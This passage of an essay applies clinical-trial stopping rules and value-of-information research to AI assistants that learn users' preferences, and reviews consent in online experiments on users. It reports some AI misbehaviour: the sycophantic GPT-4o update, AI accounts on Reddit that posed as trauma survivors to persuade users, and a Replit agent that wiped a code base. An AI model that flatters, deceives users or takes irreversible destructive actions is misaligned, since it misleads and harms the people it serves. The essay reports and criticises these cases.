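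Ellenberg, DeMets and Fleming reply that investigators can correct an exaggerated estimate with existing methods. If a treatment clearly saves lives, they see serious ethical problems in continuing to assign people to the alternative just to measure the benefit more precisely. Korn, Freidlin and Mooney cite a trial in cancer of the oesophagus that stopped after 90 patients. Three years later, 30% of those who had chemotherapy as well as radiotherapy were alive, compared with none of those who had radiotherapy alone. Bassler's group answers that few investigators make the correction, and that stopping early is ethically problematic when doctors need an accurate estimate and the trial has recorded fewer than about 500 events.

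Ellenberg and colleagues have the better argument when the choice is between living and dying, because a doctor doesn't need to know exactly how much better a treatment is to prescribe it, but Bassler's group does when a treatment is expensive or has serious side effects. A care home is usually closer to the first situation, because it mainly needs to know which option a resident prefers. How strongly she prefers it matters only if the home has to weigh her preference against something else, such as another resident's sleep.

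### Stopping on noisy reactions

In an interview in the James Lind Library's *The evolution of ways of deciding when clinical trials should stop recruiting*, Peter Armitage described the simplest sequential trial as a running series of "preferences" for one treatment or the other. An assistant could keep a similar tally of a resident's reactions to being woken, though this application is an inference.

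Suppose each reaction correctly shows what she prefers 70% of the time, and the assistant starts with a probability of 0.7 that she prefers sleep. Each reaction multiplies the odds of the preference it indicates by 7/3. Opposite reactions cancel out, so only the difference between the two counts matters. The same result holds for a test that Abraham Wald devised in the 1940s, as shown in lecture notes from LTCC, a London centre that teaches mathematics to doctoral students.

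| Net reactions for sleep | −5 | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credence that she prefers sleep | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

If the assistant stops once it is 95% sure either way, it needs three net reactions in favour of sleep but five in favour of waking, so the starting guess works against anyone with the less common preference. A resident who would rather sleep faces about seven test mornings on average and a 1.3% chance that the assistant reaches the wrong conclusion. One who would rather get up faces about eleven mornings and a 7.8% chance.

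Noise also means that a resident must stay much longer for testing to be worthwhile. One knock was worthwhile for a stay of three mornings when the reaction was perfectly clear and the payoffs were those used earlier. With these noisy reactions, testing until the agent is 95% confident beats always letting her sleep only if she stays for at least two to three weeks.

Looking at the tally every morning doesn't distort these credences the way it distorts a significance test. Whenever the assistant stops at 0.97, it will be right 97% of the time, provided that its starting credence and the 70% figure are correct. If they are wrong, McPherson's problem returns. Suppose her expression shows only how well she slept. The tally will drift at random and reach one threshold or the other after 15 mornings on average. The assistant will be more than 95% sure of her preference without having learned anything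 about it. It can make a similar mistake by counting related reactions separately, since five bad-tempered mornings during one cold are closer to one reaction than to five.

### Who should set the threshold

A higher threshold means more unwelcome mornings now but less chance of a lasting mistake. The right balance depends on what the resident values, so she should choose it if she can. Under the value-of-information rule, the assistant would stop when the drawbacks of another knock outweigh its benefits, but it would still need to know how much each kind of morning matters to her.

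Few people could name the probability at which the assistant should stop testing. A user could more easily say how many mornings of testing she would put up with, and someone could explain what she would gain from them. Four knocks would raise the chance of choosing the right routine from 70% to 84%. Testing until the assistant is 95% sure would raise it to 97%, but would take eight mornings on average and sometimes far more.

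The assistant's developer should not set the threshold alone. If the developer can use the results for every future customer, N in Anscombe's rule becomes very large, and the resident would stay in the test until the answer was almost certain. Unless she has agreed to help other people, N should count only her own remaining mornings.

When the resident can't choose, her proxy and the outside reviewers could set a limit beforehand and apply a version of Freedman's test as the mornings go by. They would look at the record and ask whether any open-minded person who knows her would still favour the other routine. This has an advantage over the assistant's own threshold, because a daughter may notice that her mother always scowls before her first cup of tea. But if the resident says plainly what she wants, the exploration ends, whatever the observers think.

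*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (2025), a guideline on reporting trials, recommends that investigators report why a trial stopped early and who decided to stop it. An assistant should record the same information for each of its tests, so that people can later tell whether the test answered its question or just ran out of time.

### Harm, deadlock and withdrawal

An assistant should stop exploring when it sees evidence of harm, even if that evidence is too weak to support a conclusion. Some clinical trials already follow this approach. In *A multi-centre, randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled clinical trial of the efficacy and safety* of chloroquine and other drugs, the trial could be stopped at the first interim analysis for harm at a Z of 2.37, but for benefit only at 4.33. If a drug made no difference, chance would produce that much apparent harm about nine times in 1,000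 and that much apparent benefit less than once in 100,000.

If an assistant in a care home is knocking on a resident's door to learn whether they like breakfast, one fall on the way there or a few days of lost appetite should be enough to end the test. Bassler and colleagues point out that early stopping exaggerates harms as readily as benefits, so after a fall the assistant should stop knocking without concluding that the resident dislikes breakfast.

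A test also needs a limit in case the answers never settle. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* notes that Wald's test may never lead to a decision if the truth lies between the two possibilities it compares. For example, a resident might like breakfast only when her friend is there, so that her reactions keep cancelling out. More knocks would then teach the assistant little about her, and the tally might cross a threshold only by luck. The assistant should stop after a number of mornings fixed in advance, keep to its best guess, and consider whether it has been testing the wrong question. The Kenyan malaria trial has a similar stopping point halfway through, for results too weak to be promising, although its investigators may continue for other reasons.

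The resident needs no evidence to withdraw from the test, because their right to leave doesn't depend on how close the assistant is to an answer.

### When to reopen the question

People change, so the assistant shouldn't treat an answer as permanent. It should reopen the question if the resident says her wishes have changed, or if something happens that could plausibly change them, such as an illness or the death of the friend she ate with. A new version of the software should use the old records instead of testing her again.

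Reactions can also give the assistant a reason to reopen the question, but it should require more than one. Suppose it stopped testing at a credence of 0.97 that a resident prefers sleep, and a carer then has to wake her for a hospital appointment. If she seems pleased, the credence falls to 0.93, below the level at which the assistant stopped. But a resident who still prefers sleep will give a misleading reaction 30% of the time. If the assistant waits until it has seen three more reactions against its conclusion than for it, which would bring the credence back to 0.7, such a resident has only about an 8% chance of ever setting off a new round of tests. The assistant should also start by asking her, if she can answer, before anyone knocks on her door.

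### Stopping too soon

So far the danger has mostly been testing for too long, but an overconfident agent will stop too soon. Suppose the assistant believes the resident's reactions are right 90% of the time, when the true figure is still 70%. One net reaction for sleep now makes it more than 95% confident, and two net reactions are enough for waking. It expects to be wrong less than 5% of the time but will be wrong about 19% of the time. Among residents who would rather get up, it will wrongly let 38% sleep.

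An agent can also stop too soon by planning badly. Chernoff and Petkau tested a procedure that ends a trial as soon as no fixed number of further patients seems worth adding. It stops much earlier than the best procedure and is far more likely to choose the worse treatment. It undervalues continuing because it ignores the investigators' freedom to stop after a few more patients if the answer becomes clear.

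If the assistant wrongly lets the resident sleep, the mistake is likely to last longer than if it wrongly wakes her, because it gets no reactions that could correct it. The assistant could require stronger evidence before deciding to let a resident sleep, but that would mean more knocks for the residents who most dislike them. A less disruptive precaution is to keep learning from mornings when someone has to wake her anyway, and to ask her again every few months whether the routine still suits her.

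## Experiments with AI assistants that can ask or act

Asking users what they want is usually better than guessing, but an assistant that asks about everything becomes a nuisance. Researchers have begun to test how AI assistants should choose between asking a question and going ahead with the task.

### Asking when the stakes justify it

Dong and colleagues tested their value-of-information method on four tasks. In a game of 20 Questions, a language model had to identify one of 100 animals. In a medical version, it had to identify one of 15 diseases, using records of real doctor-patient conversations. In the third task, it saw five of a traveller's past choices and predicted which of three new flights they would prefer. In the fourth, it shopped on a simulated website for a customer whose request left out details such as size or colour.

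Researchers compared the method with four simpler rules. Under the first, the model never asked questions, and under the second, it always asked a fixed number. The third instructed it to ask if it wasn't confident enough, and the fourth made it keep asking until its stated confidence passed a threshold. The model lost a small, fixed number of points for each question. The method matched or beat the best tuned rule in 18 of 20 conditions, by up to 1.36 points. On the flight task, GPT-4.1 asked about 1.5 questions on average with the method and predicted as well as when it always asked four.

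The main advantage of the value-of-information method is that it adjusts the number of questions to the stakes. A correct answer was worth 1 point in the animal game and 10 in diagnosis. In one diagnosis, the model was 90% confident of irritable bowel syndrome after nine questions, so the threshold rule stopped there and was wrong. The value-of-information method kept asking and correctly settled on constipation after question 13. In one animal game, it stopped at question 8 with the right answer, while the threshold rule continued to question 17.

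The count of 18 may be slightly too high. Dong and colleagues don't list the 20 conditions, and a simpler rule did better in five of their published comparisons, though three of those differences were small. The two larger losses came in 20 Questions at the highest question costs. At the very highest cost, asking nothing scored 0 and the method scored −0.96, because it still asked questions that weren't worth their cost.

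### Acting first and being corrected

In these tests the conversation ended once the assistant acted. Real users can often reply that they meant something else, so an assistant can also learn what they want by acting. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) introduces REVOIR, a method that takes this into account.

In its question-answering version, REVOIR uses a language model to list five things the user might mean and score how well each fits the conversation, then converts the scores into probabilities. It drafts five possible questions and simulates the user's answer to each under each possible meaning. It calculates the value of asking a question as the expected value of acting on the answer, minus the burden on the user of reading the question and replying.

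REVOIR calculates the value of acting in a similar way:

value of acting now = expected value of the action + chance of a correction × (value of a second attempt − cost of the correction).

The assistant estimates the chance of a correction as one minus the probability it assigns to the most likely meaning, and it asks only if asking has a higher value than acting.

Suppose an assistant is 70% sure which of two films a user means. An answer about the right film is worth 1, an answer about the wrong one is worth 0, and a question or a correction subtracts 0.1. If the user can't correct a wrong answer, the assistant should ask, because asking is worth 0.9 and answering straight away is worth 0.7. If she can correct it, the assistant should answer straight away, because that is worth 0.7 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.97.

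Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested this on ambiguous questions such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a film with several versions. REVOIR does not penalize messages up to a set length. With the most generous allowance, a small Llama model asked about 5.6 questions per conversation when users could not correct it. When users could correct it, the model asked 2.6 questions and received 1.3 corrections, and its answers were about as good. A rival method that asked until its uncertainty was low enough asked more questions when users could correct it, 9.9 instead of 3.9. With the smallest allowance, though, REVOIR's combined total of questions and corrections rose slightly when users could make corrections, from 1.9 to 2.2.

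The second test was a text simulation of a home in which an assistant prepared meals for users who had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first, and who could not correct it. REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the preferences, while a model that other researchers had trained specifically to ask questions in this task satisfied 44%. REVOIR also asked about a fifth as many questions as that model, and it scored about six percentage points higher than an assistant that always asked.

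Part of this success came from other people's preferences. REVOIR reached 56–59% only when it had example users to learn from, and satisfied about 50% without them. The example users' preferences saved others from questions, in the same way that later residents are spared a knock, but the example users were simulated.

Ordinary reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they respond, did not learn to ask questions by reasoning more. At any setting above "low" reasoning effort, GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions, and its answers improved little and unevenly. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found similar trends in other small models. They suggest that the models spend the extra effort on composing a better answer, not on checking whether they have understood the question. Larger models may behave differently.

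One small model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, often did better without asking anything because it gave long answers that covered several possible meanings, and the scoring did not penalize length. An assistant can cover several meanings when it answers a question, for example by listing four actors who played Santa, but not when it must choose between incompatible actions, such as waking a resident or letting her sleep.

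### Informative questions and useful ones

Other researchers train models to ask whatever will reduce their uncertainty most. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model to assist another AI agent that handled simulated retail customers. They rewarded each question by how much the answer raised the model's probability for the customer's true goal:

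reward = log P(goal | question and answer) − log P(goal),

averaged over the words or parts of words that describe the goal. Asking nothing earned zero, so the model had no reason to ask questions that revealed nothing. The simulated customer gave information only in reply to specific, relevant questions, because one that volunteered everything would have rewarded vague questions too.

Across five agents, the average success rate on retail and airline tasks rose from 23.6% without questions to 27.3% with the trained model, with only 0.3 extra steps per task. A larger model without this training asked twice as many questions and slightly lowered the success rate, to 23.0%. Success also levelled off or fell when Deng and colleagues allowed too many questions, perhaps because the extra conversation distracted the agent.

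One agent did better on airline tasks with the trained questioner (17.3%) than when it received the customer's full instructions at the start (16%). Deng and colleagues take this as evidence that gradual questioning can work better than giving the agent all the information at once. But there were only 50 airline tasks, so the difference is less than one task.

A question can be very informative and still be useless. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (De Lima and Yang, 2026) gives the example of a recruiter who could ask a candidate about moving to another city or about preferring coffee to tea. Each answer can resolve the same amount of uncertainty, but only the first is likely to matter to the recruiter. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues changed REVOIR to seek information for its own sake, GPT-5.4-mini asked up to 2.8 times as many questions, but its answers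 were at best slightly better.

Value-of-information methods avoid this problem only if the assistant knows which decision the answer will affect. An assistant getting to know a new resident may have no decision in mind, so it needs another way to judge which subjects are worth raising. De Lima and Yang asked 11 language models to judge which of the same pieces of information were worth raising, and the models often disagreed. Most pairs of models had correlations between 0.2 and 0.6, so what an assistant learns about someone may depend considerably on which model its developer chose.

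### Learning from corrections and rejections

An assistant can also learn without asking questions. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft. The human could see a plan of the house but the assistant couldn't, and there were more than 10^400 possible plans. Both players in this assistance game gained a point for each correct block and lost one for each mistake.

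A standard learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing, because most of its early blocks were wrong and lost points. AssistanceZero learned to predict the plan and the human's next moves, and used those predictions to choose its actions. It also learned from corrections. When it built the walls too high and the human broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

Sixteen people then tested AssistanceZero. After building a house once for practice, each person built it again alone and with each of three helpers: AssistanceZero, an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and an expert human player. The order varied, and nobody told participants which helper they had. On average, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitator's at 1.7, and the expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. This is the best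 evidence here that real people benefit from an assistant that acts while still uncertain, although a misplaced block in Minecraft is easy to see and takes one action to remove.

Many assistants propose a change and let the user accept or reject it. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, studied what happens when some proposals are hard to judge. A programmer may reject a large, good revision of her code because checking it would take all afternoon. In their model, the probability that a user accepts a proposal is

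σ(κ × (gain − ρ × difficulty)),

where σ turns any number into a probability and gives 50% at zero. The difficulty grows with the size of the change, ρ is how much difficulty puts this user off, and κ is how sharply she distinguishes good proposals from bad ones.

To learn ρ, the assistant should propose changes that the user will probably reject. Her response to a tiny change depends little on ρ, and she will almost always reject an enormous one. The most informative changes are in between, and Zhu, Katt and Kaski prove that the user is always more likely to reject these than accept them. In their example, the gain equals the size of the change and the penalty for difficulty is half the square of that size. The user is equally likely to accept or reject a change of size 2, but the most informative change has a size of about 3, and she would accept it only about 18% of the time.

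Researchers tested an assistant that plans two proposals ahead and considers what it would learn from the first response. When proposals were hard to judge, it reached the simulated user's goal in 51.5% of runs, compared with 21.5% for an assistant that looked one proposal ahead. In a second task, it always began with a proposal of low immediate value to find out which goal the user preferred, and succeeded in 81.5% of runs instead of 55%. The average result rose only from 4.53 to 4.73, because the wrong goal was worth 4 and the right one 5. When proposals were easy to judge, planning two ahead brought no benefit.

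These first proposals are exploratory actions. In the model, rejecting one uses up one of a limited number of turns but has no other effect. Real users would also spend time and attention on each proposal, and they might reasonably want to know that some suggestions are tests.

### Simulated users and chosen costs

Except in the Minecraft study, the users in these experiments were computer programs or records of past choices. Zhu, Katt and Kaski's simulated users followed the same formula the assistant used to predict them. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues checked their simulated user by asking nine people to read finished conversations and judge whether the last answer would have satisfied them. Their verdicts matched the program's in 72 of 89 cases, but they accepted 10 of the 18 answers the program had rejected. Several of those answers looked satisfactory but conflicted with the meaning the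 readers were supposed to have in mind.

The researchers also chose the penalty for asking a question, which largely determines how often an assistant asks. In the household test, each question carried a penalty of only 0.0005, while satisfying every preference was worth 1. A tired person might set the penalty much higher, and the tenth question of the day probably bothers her more than the first. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed penalty is a simplification, and they want users to be able to decline questions.

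None of the experiments tests consent. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues simulated an inattentive user who sometimes replied, "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR still performed well, but they treated these replies as noise. A real person who says this may have decided to stop answering questions, and an assistant that respects that decision should stop asking.

The experiments don't test fairness between people either. They report average success, which can't show whether some users answered most of the questions while others benefited, or whether the assistant understood some kinds of people much worse than others.

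### How the developers' rules compare

Claude's Constitution tells Anthropic's model to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. Taken alone, that instruction has the same weakness as a confidence threshold, because it doesn't account for how bad a mistake would be.

A rule stated in words may also have a limited effect. In the closest test, Dong and colleagues instructed the model to ask a question when it wasn't confident enough. On the flight task, GPT-4.1 then asked roughly one question for every two predictions and scored 0.20, compared with 0.17 when it asked nothing and 0.36 with the value-of-information method. This is weak evidence about how Claude behaves, because developers can train a model on their rules as well as instruct it.

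OpenAI's revised Model Spec forbids a model to treat its prediction of a user's judgment as the user's actual judgment. REVOIR relies on such predictions when it simulates the user's answers and corrections. That is consistent with the rule if the predictions only help REVOIR decide whether to ask, or if the user can still reject what it does. But if REVOIR acts without asking and the user can't correct it, it has substituted its prediction for the user's answer.

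### Why cheap correction matters

If a user can easily correct a mistake, acting first may bother her less than asking, because a question always takes up her time, while an action does so only when it is wrong. She also keeps the final say, because she can see the result and reject it.

REVOIR's question-answering test gives a rejected answer a value of zero, so a mistake does no harm beyond the trouble of correcting it. Adding lasting harm to the calculation shows how much depends on this. Let p be the assistant's credence that it has understood the user, q the cost of a question, c the cost of a correction, and L the harm that a correction can't undo. If answers and corrections are reliable, acting first is better when

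(1 − p)(c + L) < q.

In the film example, p was 0.7 and q and c were both 0.1, so the assistant should act first only if L is below about 0.23. If a mistake does lasting harm of 1, as much as a correct action is worth, the assistant needs to be 91% sure before it acts. If the harm is 100, it needs to be 99.9% sure.

A user can easily correct a mistake only if she notices it. The people who accepted wrong answers in the REVOIR study would not have corrected them, and a programmer may approve a large revision because she can't face checking it. The user also has to be willing to object. A resident who tells the carer "whatever's easiest for you" is unlikely to complain about the new routine, so the assistant shouldn't take her silence as approval. And if the mistake affects her room-mate, the resident's ability to correct it doesn't protect the room-mate.

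An agent that acts on its best guess can't rely on later correction if the act is irreversible. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues cite a 2025 incident in which an AI agent made by the software company Replit wiped a company's code base. Telling the agent afterwards that it had made a mistake could not by itself restore the code. Deng and colleagues' questioner has a related weakness, because it considers asking only after the agent has used a tool. That works if the tool looked up an order, but not if it cancelled a ticket that the airline won't reissue.

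After an irreversible mistake, a correction can only improve what the assistant does next time. The person harmed by the mistake may gain little from that, or nothing if the lesson helps only other users, so the assistant needs her agreement before it acts. It can often avoid the problem by doing the reversible part first, such as drafting an email or marking files for deletion, and asking her before it sends or deletes anything.

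## Online experiments on users, and what people say about being experimented on

Most of the assistants in those experiments practised on simulated users. Companies with millions of real users can test on them, usually with an A/B test. They randomly give some users one version of a product and others a different version, then compare what the two groups do. The users often don't know they are in a test.

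### Facebook's emotional contagion study

For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of about 700,000 users to test whether the emotions people read about affect the emotions they express. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock reported the results in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014). Software sorted friends' posts by whether they contained positive or negative words, then hid some positive posts from one group of users and some negative posts from another. Each group had a control group that lost a similar share of posts at random, to separate the effect of emotional content from the effect of a shorter feed.

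Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion* reports that users who saw fewer negative posts wrote slightly more positive words and slightly fewer negative ones, and that hiding positive posts had the opposite effect. The researchers counted words, which shows that people wrote differently but is weaker evidence that they felt differently.

Nobody asked the users for permission. Science-Based Medicine's *Did Facebook and PNAS violate human research protections in an unethical experiment* quotes the researchers' justification that everyone accepts Facebook's data policy before opening an account, "constituting informed consent for this research". But these users had never heard of the study, so they couldn't judge whether they wanted to take part.

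After publication, critics complained mainly about the lack of consent and of any meaningful outside review. PNAS raised questions about consent and users' chance to opt out in an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*. Facebook apologized and promised to change its internal review.

A commentary published by KevinMD (2014) pointed out that companies have an odd incentive to keep their experiments private. The Common Rule doesn't cover internal tests such as Google's comparison of 41 shades of blue to see which got more clicks on advertisements. According to the commentary, if Facebook had run its experiment purely for its own purposes and kept the results to itself, there would have been no controversy, even though users would have seen the same feeds and nobody outside the company would have learned anything.

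### Undisclosed AI accounts on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI to argue with people on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to change it. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, describe the study's design and analyse the 1,532 comments, from 33 accounts, that the forum's moderators later released.

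For each post, language models wrote sixteen possible replies, another model picked the most promising one, and an account posted it after a random delay. Some replies were generic. Others drew on the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which a model had guessed from the user's past posts. The rest came from a model trained on comments that had changed people's minds on the forum. The researchers instructed the models not to prioritize ethical considerations.

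The people in these arguments did not know that they were talking to software or taking part in a study. The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March, after it had ended, and the moderators told users in April. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The researchers' draft paper was taken offline, and the lead investigator received a formal warning.

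Jaidka and Ahmed found that 43% of the comments included a claim to a social, professional or personal identity, such as being a trauma counsellor or survivor. All of these claims were false. About 65% of the comments appealed to personal experience, and 93% disagreed with or corrected the other person. Earlier studies of the forum had found that most human replies contained no claim to authority.

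These percentages are approximate because a language model did the labelling. The researchers checked samples of its work, but they consider their highest accuracy figures an upper limit because they had used the same examples to improve the model's instructions. They also didn't compare the AI comments with human comments in the same threads.

The false identities were a worse wrong than the failure to ask for consent, because even a user who had agreed to research on the forum would not have agreed to confide in an invented survivor. The experiment also affected everyone else who read the threads, and Jaidka and Ahmed suggest that researchers may need to consult a community as well as its individual members. The researchers had the models learn about each user only to find out what would persuade that person. This matters here because an assistant that guesses someone's values in order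 to serve them could use the same guesses to change their mind.

### A model update that users liked

The third case involved a poor measure of success. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily.

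OpenAI explained in May 2025 that it had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. It had then run an A/B test on a small number of users, a routine step before a release, and they seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, so it weighed the testers' unease against the favourable results and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision. Its explanation did not mention asking the users in the test for separate consent.

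Random assignment can't prevent this kind of mistake. Suppose 60% of users are pleased with a flattering answer on the day they get it, and 50% with a frank one, but a month later only 30% are still glad of the flattering advice, compared with 50% for the frank advice. A company that tests for same-day approval will choose flattery, and running the test on a million users instead of a thousand will only make it more confident in the wrong choice.

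Jaidka and Ahmed cite a 2025 study by Myra Cheng and colleagues that suggests how people can approve of advice that isn't in their interests. Leading models endorsed users' actions much more often than people did, and this endorsement made users more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair a damaged relationship. A thumbs-up is therefore weak evidence of what someone values. A company could ask users again a few weeks later, or ask what they wanted from the advice before they saw any. Both methods would be slower but would come closer to measuring what people endorse on reflection.

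### How platforms justify testing without asking

Companies and researchers most often justify these experiments by pointing to the terms of service. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) describes an experiment on 1% of the users of a platform it calls TipTop. All users had to opt in to random assignment for market research and A/B tests when they opened an account, so the experiment ran without their knowledge. The paper presents this as an advantage, because people who know that researchers are watching may behave differently. But nobody could use the platform without opting in, so the opt-in did not give users a choice about the experiment.

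Engineers at Meta defended testing without consent at greater length in *Predictive Response Optimization* (Wilson, Goh and colleagues, 2025). They built a system for Facebook and Instagram that learns how to respond to accounts suspected of scraping (collecting data automatically). Its possible responses include doing nothing, demanding a code sent by text message, and disabling the account. The system treats the choice as a bandit problem.

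The exploration had visible drawbacks. When the engineers added a new response that logged accounts out and limited them to one device, the system used it erratically for about a month. During that time, the test group of more than a million accounts scraped more and used Facebook less. By the end, the new response had cut automated requests by 3%.

The engineers argued that they couldn't ask for consent in advance because they didn't know which accounts the system would flag. A special consent procedure would have taken a lot of engineering work, and users who knew about the study might have acted differently or refused to join, which would have biased the results. They relied instead on "proxy consent" from the company and on the terms of service. To limit harm, they included only accounts that their software had flagged as abusive with more than 90% precision.

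This is a fairly good argument for fighting abuse, since a platform can't usefully ask scrapers which countermeasures to test. But at 90% precision, a test group of that size could still include up to about 100,000 innocent accounts. The proxy is also a company that benefits from the test and doesn't speak for the users. The engineers acknowledge that nobody has rigorously tested whether asking for consent would bias such studies. The argument is much weaker for learning what ordinary users value, because they have no reason to hide it and the company can ask them.

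In 2019, US Senators Mark Warner and Deb Fischer introduced the DETOUR Act (Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction). The bill would have required online services with more than 100 million users to get informed consent before dividing users into groups for behavioural or psychological experiments. Accepting a general service agreement would not have counted as consent. The services would also have needed an independent review board and had to disclose their experiments regularly. Senators reintroduced the bill in 2021 and 2023, but Congress passed none of the versions.

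Such a law would probably cover a chatbot company that gives different groups of users different personalities to see which they prefer. It is less clear whether the law would cover an assistant that tries something on one user to learn about that user, because nobody is sorting users into groups.

Dickinson (2024), in *The Patterns of Digital Deception*, warns that broad restrictions on digital technology hamper useful services along with fraudulent ones. He argues that existing law already forbids online deception and that the authorities lack the means to enforce it. That is a reasonable objection to new rules about fraud, but better enforcement of fraud law wouldn't protect users from most undisclosed tests, because a company can run one without cheating anybody out of money.

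### Whether people object to experiments as such

People may have objected to Facebook's study because they dislike experiments, or only because they dislike having their emotions manipulated. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, tried to separate these explanations in 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In one, a hospital director wants doctors to follow a safety checklist. Some participants read that the director prints it on every doctor's badge, some that the director hangs it on a poster in every room, and some that the director randomly assigns patients to one method or the other to see which works better. Each participant rated one decision from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). The average rating was 3.93 for the badge, 4.35 for the poster, and 2.74 for the experiment.

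Meyer and colleagues found the same pattern for genetic testing, self-driving cars, retirement plans and several other subjects, though not for basic income. Healthcare workers objected about as much as the public. The pattern was weaker but still present when patients already got one of two blood pressure drugs depending on which doctor was free.

In the four experiments where researchers categorized the participants' comments, 18% of those who read about a test complained that nobody had asked for consent or given notice. Fewer than 1% of those who read about a policy applied to everyone made this complaint, although nobody in that story had been asked either. Some participants also believed that the experts already knew, or should have known, which option was better.

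Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, replied that people can reject an experiment without objecting to experimentation itself. Suppose a host can serve a dessert with milk or one with peanuts, and 30% of the guests can't have milk while a different 30% can't have peanuts. Serving everyone the same dessert is a problem for 30% of the guests, but assigning the desserts at random is a problem for 60%, because each of them might get the one they can't eat.

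Meyer and colleagues' own figures are consistent with this explanation. In the retirement scenario, 19.4% of participants objected to each policy and 36.8% objected to the test. If nobody disliked both policies, up to 38.8% could have objected to the test because they disliked one of them.

To estimate the real overlap, Dietvorst and colleagues asked 99 new people to rate both policies in seven of the scenarios, then used the results to pair up the original ratings as if each pair came from one person. With this pairing, the experiments averaged 3.48 and the less-liked policy in each pair averaged 3.44, so the aversion disappeared. They criticized the hospital and drug scenarios for a different reason, which was that only people who read about the experiment learned that the director knew of two ways to prevent deadly infections and would give each patient just one. Meyer's group objected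 to describing the pairing as fixing an error, and maintained in a published reply that people are sometimes truly averse to experiments.

Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) tested the disagreement directly in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*. They had 1,955 people each rate all three decisions, which let them compare each person's rating of the experiment with that person's rating of the policy they liked less.

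| Scenario | Less-liked policy, average rating | Experiment, average rating | Ranked the experiment best | Ranked it worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital checklist | 3.63 | 3.33 | 37% | 46% |
| Blood pressure drugs | 3.86 | 3.47 | 59% | 37% |
| Genetic testing | 3.65 | 3.17 | 23% | 55% |
| Retirement plans | 3.77 | 3.36 | 34% | 49% |
| Self-driving cars | 3.31 | 3.62 | 42% | 31% |

People rated the experiment below even their less-liked policy in four of the five scenarios, so the dessert explanation can't fully explain the low ratings. Two of those four, genetic testing and retirement plans, came from the set that Dietvorst and colleagues had reanalysed. But people were divided. Across the five studies, 24% objected to the experiment but to neither policy, and 37% ranked the experiment best. For the blood pressure drugs, most participants ranked it first even though its average rating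 was the lowest.

### Later replications, and a choice with real effects

In 2023, Nina Mazar, Christian Elbæk and Panagiotis Mitkidis reported seven more studies. According to Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb*, they found the aversion to experiments when they repeated one of the original studies exactly, but not in their other six studies, which used more countries, different wording and more ways to respond. They concluded that the effect doesn't generalize.

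Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) argue in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* that the six studies do not show that experiment aversion lacks robustness. The studies changed many things at once, including the tense of the story and the number of hospitals to judge, so nobody can tell which change mattered. Some of the measures still showed aversion. The long descriptions may also have tired participants and led them to answer carelessly.

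In *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials*, Vogt, Heck and colleagues surveyed 2,149 clinicians and 2,909 other Americans in 2020 and 2021. Depending on the scenario, 28–57% rated the experiment below both of the treatments it compared, and 6–35% rated it above both. Respondents showed no significant aversion to trials of new COVID-19 drugs and vaccines. One likely reason is that nobody could suppose doctors already knew the answer. If so, many people apply something like equipoise without having heard of it, and an agent that wants to explore should make its uncertainty plain. But the scenarios differed in other ways too, and respondents also showed no significant aversion to an experiment on reopening schools.

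These surveys all asked about hypothetical decisions. In *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025) gave people a real one. A German programme that helps low-income households replace old refrigerators could encourage them with a letter or with a reminder inside the appliance. In a hypothetical version of the choice, 39% of participants judged a randomized comparison the most moral option, and 61% said they would choose it. In another group, whose members knew their choice might decide what happened to 200 actual households, 72% chose the experiment. Among 75 policy experts and practitioners, 67% chose it.

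So moral disapproval in a survey may be a poor guide to what people will choose. But these participants were choosing an experiment on other people, and some could earn money later by predicting its results. The treatment, a letter about a refrigerator, was also very mild. The study can't show that people would agree to be in an experiment themselves, let alone one that affects something they care about.

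### How people react to a chatbot that infers their values

An assistant that learns what a user values only by reading what she writes doesn't have to experiment on her. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, studied how people feel about an AI learning their values this way. Twenty people texted a chatbot for a month, averaging about 159 exchanges each, then spent two hours in an interview examining what a model had concluded about them. They saw a map of the subjects that seemed to matter to them, answers the model had written as if it were them, and its explanations. The model also predicted their answers to a 57-item questionnaire about their values.

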